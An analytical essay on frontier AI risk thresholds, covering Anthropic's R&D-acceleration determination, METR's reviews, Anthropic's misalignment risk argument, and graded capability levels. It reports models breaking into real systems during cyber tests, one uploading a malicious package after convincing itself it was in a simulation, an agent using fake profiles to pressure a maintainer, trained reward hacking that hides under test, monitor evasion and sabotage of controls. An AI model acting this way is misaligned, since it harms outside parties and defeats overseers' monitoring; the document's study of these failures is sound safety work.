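For much of 2026, Anthropic reported that its models were not close to the threshold. In June, it said that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research and on the expected trend of improvement. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, saying that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the pace test is about the trend, which can get steeper even while a model stays on it.

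In August Anthropic still believed it had not met the threshold. By then it had developed Model 2, an unreleased model that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) describes as more capable than Mythos 5. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's production systems, and research was significantly faster as a result. But Zinner quotes the company's conclusion that the leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

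Anthropic was also fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, although it thought its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. The cause matters because the pace test doesn't count a doubling that comes almost entirely from hiring or computing power.

METR had access to the unredacted report for the review in which it called a crossing plausible. It calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

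The figure of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress accurately enough to distinguish the two. It is better evidence that the answer was uncertain in July than that the threshold hadn't been met.

METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. In its review of that report's section on automated research, it objected to the small sample and coarse answers in a staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. From the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

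### METR's investigation of the speed-up

METR then examined data inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Staff there showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys, and METR held about 15 interviews. METR published its report on November 5, and thezvi quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

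The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

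| Estimate | What it is based on | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Leading indicators | Less than 2 |
| METR, review of that report | Figures in the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Data without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR, November investigation | Index scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 system card | Repeated fits to the trend | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) |

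METR based the 1.97 and 1.9 figures on different data, and the range around the later one easily includes the earlier one, so the drop does not show that progress slowed between July and October. The comparison with the 1.7 in the Haiku card is more important. METR attributes its higher figure to new models that Anthropic had not yet released, so anyone who followed only public models would have seen less of the acceleration.

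METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from the use of AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

The 80 percent estimate makes it harder to say whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold. If AI caused 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, and the current pace is roughly 1.6 times that. On a strict reading, the April policy compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, so the relevant figure is 1.6, well short of 2. Compared with the company's own past, the figure is 1.9. METR stressed that the 80 percent is very uncertain,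 so 1.6 is at best a rough guide, but the result clearly depends as much on the choice of baseline as on the measurement.

METR warned that the historical baseline may be too low because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 percent higher, 1.9 would also fall to about 1.6. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on these than in general. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the wider concern that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have actually automated AI research, or whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

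The estimate could also prove too low in the future, because automating more of the work might accelerate progress further. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent this over the following 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Readers can check little of this themselves. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious, given METR's concerns, but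 the redactions leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges.

### The November declaration

Anthropic used its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before selling shares to the public, to announce that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared the original, filed on October 26, with the later versions. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

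The determination rested on future models and the overall rate of progress. In the same filing, Anthropic deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to replacing the research staff. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at the company.

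The two documents are compatible. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the policy to apply, so the company can meet the threshold on a forecast before any of its models does. This rule makes sense because benchmark scores for a new model reflect research done months earlier. By the time a faster trend is clear from the scores, the company may already be moving faster still.

thezvi argues that Anthropic should have said that Mythos 5.2 met the threshold as well. When Anthropic fitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits gave an acceleration of 2 or more, and he says that a company cannot rule out a crossing on those numbers. He is right about that, and for biological weapons Anthropic has applied safeguards when it could not rule out a crossing. But most of the fits were below 2, so the numbers don't show that a crossing had happened either. The disagreement is about who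 bears the burden of proof. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her organisation's published estimate, writing that it looked to her as though the company had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

A forecast gives earlier warning than a measurement but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not share. Recent forecasts in this area have also been poor. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both underestimated progress, which is some reason to take Anthropic's expectation seriously.

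On November 5, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how fast progress was moving inside Anthropic and where the company stood relative to the policy. A useful report would include the forecast behind the determination, so readers could later compare that forecast with what happened.

### When no single model has crossed the threshold

Anthropic met the pace test while it was still well short of the replacement test. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's own measurements, in which Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Staff similarly told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them.

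Models can speed up a team a great deal by doing the parts they are good at, while people still choose the experiments and correct the mistakes. METR had found this possibility missing from the February report. An observer who watched only for models replacing people would have concluded in November that the threshold was still some way off. A threshold that requires a model to do a person's whole job will be a late indicator of such a speedup, perhaps met long after the pace of research has doubled.

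The pace test has a different drawback as the capability condition in a two-condition definition, because it describes a company's research programme and the definition needs a yes or no for each model. Suppose an analyst lists Anthropic's models on November 10 and marks those that the company considers to have met the AI research threshold. She would mark none, although the company has met it. P(C) would be zero for her list, but that would not be evidence that AI is not yet accelerating its own development.

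Parts of Anthropic's policy have the same gap. In the April version, some rules apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions. If later versions kept that wording, a declaration that the company as a whole had crossed the threshold would leave it unclear which models, if any, the rule covers. Anthropic could resolve this by treating its most capable model as having crossed the threshold whenever the company has.

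### The case for keeping human comparisons

Human comparisons are still the easiest to understand. A legislator with no technical training can see why it would matter if a model could do the work of a research staff or help an untrained person make a weapon. A change in the slope of a benchmark index takes much more explaining. Rodriguez admits that even she finds "twice as fast" hard to grasp, so she describes what changed over two ordinary years. In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photo, and by late 2025 Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a messaging app.

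Human comparisons also describe some dangers more directly. If a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, the company might no longer have people who understood its research well enough to notice that something was wrong. Doubling the pace of research would not necessarily have that effect, because experts could still be closely involved. The replacement test is therefore worth keeping, although the pace test gave the earlier warning.

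The comparisons would work better if developers recorded how far above or below the human level a model was. The share of research that Claude leads shows movement towards replacement long before anyone could declare it complete. The graders' figure of 15 working days similarly indicates the distance from the human level on tasks that people can no longer finish in the time available. Such measures are easy to explain because they use people as the unit, and they can keep changing after a model passes the original mark. They fail only when nobody could do the work in any amount of time, or when no expert can judge whether it is right.

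## What must be shown once dangerous capability is assumed

If a model lacks a dangerous capability, its developer can justify releasing it with the simple argument that it could not cause the catastrophe in question, whatever its aims. Once the model has the capability, the developer has to argue that the model would not try to cause the catastrophe, or that people and safeguards would stop it if it tried.

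Those arguments are harder to support. Evaluators can often show that a model lacks a capability by giving it one easy task, but no comparably simple test shows how it tends to behave. A model that behaves well in 10,000 tests may still behave badly in a situation the tests left out, and users will put it in far more situations than evaluators can invent. An argument from safeguards also depends on the developer's competence, because a misconfigured monitor offers no protection, whereas a model that lacks a skill lacks it wherever it is deployed.

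### Anthropic's reports from the pilot to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's published risk assessments show the change over about ten months, starting with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for obligations the company might face later, since its Responsible Scaling Policy had so far taken effect mainly because of concerns about misuse by people. The report covers sabotage, defined as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Its authors judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

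Much of the argument in the pilot depended on the model's lack of capability. In the main report, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and also that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection. The report's first key claim about the model was that it was unreliable on highly complex tasks. Anthropic did not consider these general points sufficient, so it also examined the most important routes to sabotage one at a time.

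In 2025, a model's limited ability had been a reason to think it couldn't do the harm. By February 2026, limited ability had a smaller role. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues first from what the company expected, given its experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. It argues next from the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations Anthropic uses to find out how a model is disposed to behave. It then cites limited ability as a reason to think that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment. The sabotage section of Anthropic's Risk Report from the same month opens with the same two claims about expectations and assessment.

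METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and found several of its supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident in its own conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is sensible to use, but it is available only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model.

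When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it examined capabilities that included reasoning out of sight, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Most of these would help a model hide misalignment. Although the model was its best-aligned, Anthropic rated it as riskier than earlier ones and gave its general skill, once a source of reassurance, as the main reason.

### The August argument

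The August 2026 report covers Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and sets the argument out much more formally. Anthropic tries to estimate the catastrophic harm that it should expect from misaligned computations after safeguards have done what they can. The total has one part for known misalignment and two for unknown misalignment, which is either pervasive or context-dependent, meaning confined to circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss:

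R = R(known) + R(unknown, pervasive) + R(unknown, context-dependent)

Each part is a product of three factors:

R(kind) = P × H × U

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. Both equations are true by definition, as thezvi observes, so the conclusion depends on what Anthropic can show about the factors. Most of the company's numbered main claims are about a particular factor.

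| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Expected harm (H) | Fraction not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Argued together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

A product is small if any one of its factors is small enough, so Anthropic can make a weak claim in one column if it has a strong claim in another. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it relies mostly on the first column. It has not seen such misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways, and it thinks its assessment would probably have found any in the new ones. Claim 6 is therefore modest. thezvi rejects even this, because misalignment that is both widespread and unknown must already have got past the company's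 checks, so it is unlikely to be stopped later.

He also objects to the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it, a condition that would be rare in a laboratory and common everywhere else. Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4 than in Claim 3, and it lists as one of the report's limitations that this sort of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

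Claim 5 depends on repetition. For harm that people could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would have to make many attempts, that many of these would happen where the company is watching, that it would notice at least one, and that it would then put a stop to the problem. If each attempt has an independent chance d of detection, the chance of noticing at least one of k attempts is

1 − (1 − d)^k

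If a monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of 30. But if the monitor has a blind spot for one kind of action, 30 attempts of that kind are no easier to notice than one. Someone also has to recognise the attempt as serious, and thezvi doubts that it would look very different from the minor misconduct Anthropic already sees and tolerates. Repetition doesn't help with irreversible harm, since a single success might be enough. Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible harm, which thezvi finds less convincing.

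The three-part sum leaves some risks out. It covers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, escape from the company's control and interference in the decisions of major governments. Claim 7 is that this list is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. On Claim 7, thezvi answers that preparing for eight named dangers teaches a developer little about how it would cope with a danger not on the list.

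### How much depends on covert capabilities

Claim 1 supports most of the table but does not appear in it. Anthropic holds that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain them. Its evidence is that the models do badly on tests of the skills needed to undermine that oversight.

If Claim 1 is true, the fact that Anthropic has seen no serious hidden misalignment in earlier models is evidence that they had none, because a model that could not hide it would have shown it. The same reasoning supports the low estimate of harm from known misalignment, because Anthropic has then probably observed most of the problem. It also supports Claim 5, because monitoring works best on a model that can't get around it. Only the high probability of known misalignment, the least reassuring entry in the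 table, clearly does not depend on Claim 1.

Anthropic acknowledges this dependence in the report. If its models did have strong covert capabilities, many of the other claims would fail too. An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the total. H is the chance of a catastrophe if no safeguard works, and U is the chance that the safeguards fail.

| Kind of misalignment | If Claim 1 is true (P × H × U) | Per million | If Claim 1 is false (P × H × U) | Per million |
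|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.01% × 10% | 10 | 100% × 0.02% × 50% | 100 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 1% × 1% × 40% | 40 | 10% × 1% × 90% | 900 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 20% × 0.1% × 10% | 20 | 40% × 0.1% × 50% | 200 |
| Total | | 70 | | 1,200 |

No single factor rises more than tenfold, but the total rises 17-fold because several factors rise together. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure of Claim 1. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 183 per million, and about two-thirds of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the claim is false. If she could fund one more piece of research, it should probably be on Claim 1.

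Claim 1 also restores a capability condition, though a narrower one than the general thresholds that frontier models have been passing. On this view, a model belongs in the dangerous class only if it is misaligned, capable of great harm, and able to hide what it is doing. A model that passes the general thresholds can still fall outside the class because it lacks the ability to act covertly. According to Anthropic, all of its models lack this ability, so nobody needs to settle exactly how misaligned each one is.

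 On Anthropic's account it keeps out every model the company has, so nobody needs to settle exactly how misaligned each one is.

Every frontier model may eventually meet this narrower condition too. Anthropic lists the possibilities that relevant capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale, and that covert capabilities are already stronger than it believes. The second possibility is hard to rule out by testing, since a model with strong covert capabilities might not display them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But the model could also evade some monitoring when evaluators instructed it to try, which weakens the grounds for relying on oversight.

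Redwood Research questions whether developers' confidence in alignment assessments is justified. A developer can defend an assessment by showing that the model lacks the ability to defeat it, or by planting misaligned behavior in similar models and checking that the assessment finds it. Redwood argues that neither kind of evidence is strong at present. For example, planted behavior may be easier to find than misaligned behavior that arises on its own. But Redwood also suggests that coherent misaligned goals may survive training only if the model has strong covert capabilities. If so, a model without those capabilities is less likely to be misaligned, and Claim 1 lowers P directly.

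Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that ambitious goals could spread among AI systems after release, when the assessment is already over. The post considers this the most plausible way for current systems to become consistently adversarial. It still considers this outcome quite unlikely, but that judgment also depends on limited capabilities, because current systems are poor at reliability, stealth and long-term planning.

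### The test incidents and the move to "low"

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's account of the model's reasoning, in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

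Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also found that no model tried to conceal what it did or to coordinate with other agents, and some tried to stop the task. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack and its released products have safeguards that the tests lacked.

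These findings leave out a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute revealed on August 4. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent running on Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer. That behavior is harder to describe as recklessness without deception. Other companies besides Anthropic had similar problems. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

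For the August argument, the slow discovery matters at least as much as the behavior. Anthropic had already put the probability of known misalignment at "high", so another example hardly changes P. But the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Casar letter says nothing suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This delay bears on U, the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Monitoring test runs differs from monitoring everyday use, and nobody had meant the tests to reach the internet, but a safeguard failure caused by an unnoticed mistake is still a safeguard failure.

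The incidents also show a limit of the narrower capability condition. None of the four involved concealment, so a definition that requires strong covert capabilities would have excluded the models behind them. The damage was far from catastrophic, but even unconcealed harm can continue for months if nobody checks for it.

Anthropic published the report on August 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic had downgraded the verdict it gave itself in February. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because the recent incidents had made it less certain. It also retroactively changed the February rating to "low".

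thezvi agrees that the risk is at least "low" and leans towards "medium", while admitting that nobody has strictly defined these words. He points out, too, that Claim 8 already puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so "very low" was hard to defend whatever had happened in the tests. The lack of definitions makes the rating a poor substitute for a threshold. A reader can tell that Anthropic has become more worried, but not whether the estimated risk has gone up by a fifth or by a factor of ten.

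Outside review of the argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot test the models, and Claim 1 is about what tests would find. METR expects different terms for future reviews, after Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators.

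### Misalignment comes in degrees

If capability no longer separates frontier models, misalignment has to, and whether a model is misaligned often has no yes-or-no answer. When Anthropic studied misbehaving agents in the summer of 2026, its researchers asked whether a model had made an ordinary mistake or had understood the conflict with its operator and gone ahead anyway. They looked at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behavior changed in slightly different versions of the situation. They also read its written reasoning, but cautiously, because such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The Mythos 5 incident doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model saw the problem but then reasoned its way to a false belief that, if true, would have removed it.

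A model that misbehaves less often can also do more harm. Suppose one model does something mildly objectionable in one task out of 100, with a harm of 1 on some scale, and another does something severe in one task out of 100,000, with a harm of 10,000. The expected harm per task is 0.01 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, so the second is ten times worse even though it misbehaves a thousand times less often. A definition based only on whether a model is misaligned puts both in the same class, and one based on the number of incidents wrongly ranks the first as more dangerous.

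### Tests that models recognise

A developer who wants to show that a model would not do something has to rely largely on how it behaves in tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepted in its August report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. If they do, good behavior in tests is weaker evidence. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but concedes that it measures imperfectly whether models recognize them.

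In one of the company's experiments, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be a habitual reward hacker, a model that gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. They then gave it coding problems that it could not solve honestly. When they described the exercise as a test for reward hacking, the model hacked significantly less, often reasoning that it was expected not to hack. The same description made no significant difference to how much the model hacked before this training. The experiment shows that a model can keep a habit while a test for that habit gives a reassuring result, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately trained this one to hack.

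The size of the error depends on how often a model recognises a test and how much its behavior then changes. Take a model that misbehaves 0.1 percent of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 5 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will measure

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If the model almost always treats the situation as real during deployment, the rate will be close to 5 percent, more than eight times what the evaluators found.

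In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, the models mistook real systems for a simulation and behaved worse as a result. More realistic tests would not remove this problem, and might make it worse if models learn that realistic surroundings are often artificial. A developer therefore also needs to know how a model behaves when it wrongly believes that nothing is at stake.

### Rare failures need many trials

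thezvi reports that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, and that the company's review of them found three incidents. This works out at one in about 47,000. It is a loose figure, since many of the runs may have given a model no reason to go near a real system, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. But it gives an idea of the scale. At that rate, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would have a 98 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

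If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Even at a rate of one in a million, a model that customers gave ten million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

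Capability tests rarely need many trials, because one working attack is enough to show that a model can build one. One bad result also shows that a misalignment failure is possible, but a claim of safety depends on how rare such failures are. Once dangerous capability is assumed, developers therefore have to estimate the failure rate, which takes more trials.

### Behavior still separates models

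Misalignment can still help us compare models. The best evidence that large differences remain is a study of 13 frontier models by Huang and colleagues, whose three-factor score predicted failures in simulated cases. They divided the three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation and deception, and measured them with 29 sets of tasks. They then built 20 scenarios in which a model might, for example, undermine a competing agent or pursue a hidden objective, and ran 20 versions of each. An older model, GPT-4.1, acted as the monitor.

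The models differed little in their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, and the researchers concluded that hazardous knowledge had largely saturated at the frontier. The models varied more in autonomy and cyber skills, and most in monitoring evasion. Most were good at recognising that they were being observed, with an average score of 0.71, but the average for sabotaging controls was 0.21, with wide differences between models. Above a certain level, general capability no longer predicted how the models ranked by risk.

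The researchers also changed a model's behavior without making it much less capable. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B against its own worst tendencies, and its failure rate in the simulated cases fell from 32 to 25 percent. When they also told the monitor which weaknesses to expect, the rate fell to 22 percent. The model's average on five general tests fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. Under a capability threshold, the model would have been in the same class before and after the training.

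The correlation of 0.84 between score and failure rate is imprecise. With only 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and even that range assumes the models are independent, although five of them are Qwen models. The score includes capability, so the result does not show that behavior alone predicts failure. In at least one scenario, the model was instructed to carry out the harmful act, so a failure there may reflect obedience more than any aim of the model's own. The models were also older than those that reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. The study supports comparing models by behavior, but the scores, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, do not show where a developer should set a cutoff.

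### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI applied such a limit in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

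Dangerous capability cannot have been the deciding difference. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month with a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, in November. The model between them failed on behavior. We would expect this if misalignment, rather than capability, now distinguishes models that are all capable enough to be dangerous. The failure also shows that alignment tests can produce unwelcome results and that a company will sometimes accept the consequences, which makes passing results somewhat more believable.

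OpenAI had prepared for this over the summer. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring, and strengthen its alignment training and alignment thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

An alignment standard has an advantage over a fixed capability threshold because a developer can retrain a model that fails, or train its successor, to meet it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving its predecessor, and did not have to make it less capable. But if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the model may have learned to do well on the tests without becoming much safer outside them. The developer could also relax the standard, and outsiders could not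 compare the new one with the old if the old one had never been published.

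## Graded capability levels

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior without estimating how much harm the model might have done. An analyst who wants to track risk over time needs that estimate, and a yes-or-no capability condition no longer helps her once every model meets it. The simplest fix is to grade capability, replacing the single threshold with several ordered levels or a continuous score. Capability then still affects the result after every model has passed the lowest threshold.

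### Weighting misaligned models by severity

Suppose an analyst sorts models into levels and gives each level k a severity sₖ, the harm she expects from a misaligned model at that level. With M for misalignment, as before, and L for a model's level, the expected harm from a model drawn at random is

E = Σₖ P(M and L = k) × sₖ

Someone assessing a list of known models can skip the probabilities and add up the severities of the misaligned ones. For example, the list might include four misaligned models, all above the old threshold, each assigned an invented severity of 1, 10 or 100.

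| Level | Severity | Misaligned models, earlier | Harm, earlier | Misaligned models, later | Harm, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Total | | 4 | 112 | 4 | 400 |

The total more than triples as the models improve, while the yes-or-no count stays at four. The total is also a better guide to what to fix first. Correcting the level 3 model at the earlier date would have removed 100 of the 112 units of harm, while correcting a level 1 model would have removed one. Either correction would have lowered the yes-or-no count from four to three.

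The formula uses probabilities because analysts seldom know for certain which models are misaligned. A level 3 model with a 2 percent chance of being misaligned contributes 2 units, twice as much as a level 1 model that is certainly misaligned. A better-aligned model can therefore pose more risk than a less capable one, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did.

The two-condition definition is a special case of the formula, with a severity of zero below the threshold and one above it. Adding levels restores the information lost to saturation, but the analyst must then estimate the harm for each level, and she adopted a surrogate to avoid such estimates. This is still a little easier than a full risk assessment, because she needs only the relative sizes of the severities to follow a trend.

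### The levels Google DeepMind and OpenAI use

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines two kinds of capability level. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could heighten the risk of severe harm. At a Tracked Capability Level, a kind the company introduced in April, the harm would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind does not quantify "severe" or "significant". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both levels describe a model that helps people with low to medium resources, and they differ only in the scale of the expected harm. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level so far.

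At both tracked and critical levels, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case, an assessable argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post the company updated in April 2026, that the tracked levels are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner.

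A level below the critical one provides an earlier warning, but it is no help once every model has passed the critical one. To keep capability informative after that, a developer needs levels higher up. Google DeepMind's treatment of misalignment comes closer to this, because it has a tracked level with two critical levels above it:

- **Stealth and situational awareness (tracked).** The model can discover and use details of its deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that the company cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control.
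- **Research acceleration (critical).** People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.
- **Research automation (critical).** The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable cost.

Good alignment counts for less at the critical levels. Google DeepMind can accept a model at the tracked level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. At the research levels, the company must judge that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, and the model's propensities are only one consideration. The recommended protection against theft of the model's weights also rises, from level 3 on the research organisation RAND's security scale for acceleration to level 4 for automation.

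OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, both concern severe harm. The company defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model significantly increases the danger from existing routes to such harm, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. These definitions rank Critical above High but do not indicate how many times worse it is. In biology, OpenAI mentions millions of deaths at Critical but gives no comparable figure for High.

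The two levels can also be far apart. A model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. A model that doubled or tripled the pace would still be only High, unless it was also a superhuman researcher. Two levels are better than one, but a model's capability can still increase greatly without changing its level.

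### A ladder for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal, in which AI companies would share a graded set of minimum thresholds for cyberattacks. The paper calls them floors because any company could still set stricter ones.

They begin with a model of harm. For each route of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between the totals with and without it. If an attack has several steps, P is the product of the chances of getting through each one, given success in the steps before.

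Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, about 73 percent of it from commonplace crime such as phishing rather than elite intrusions. This figure is rough because the researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and left out the help AI gives defenders. They show that $18.25 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the additional commonplace crime.

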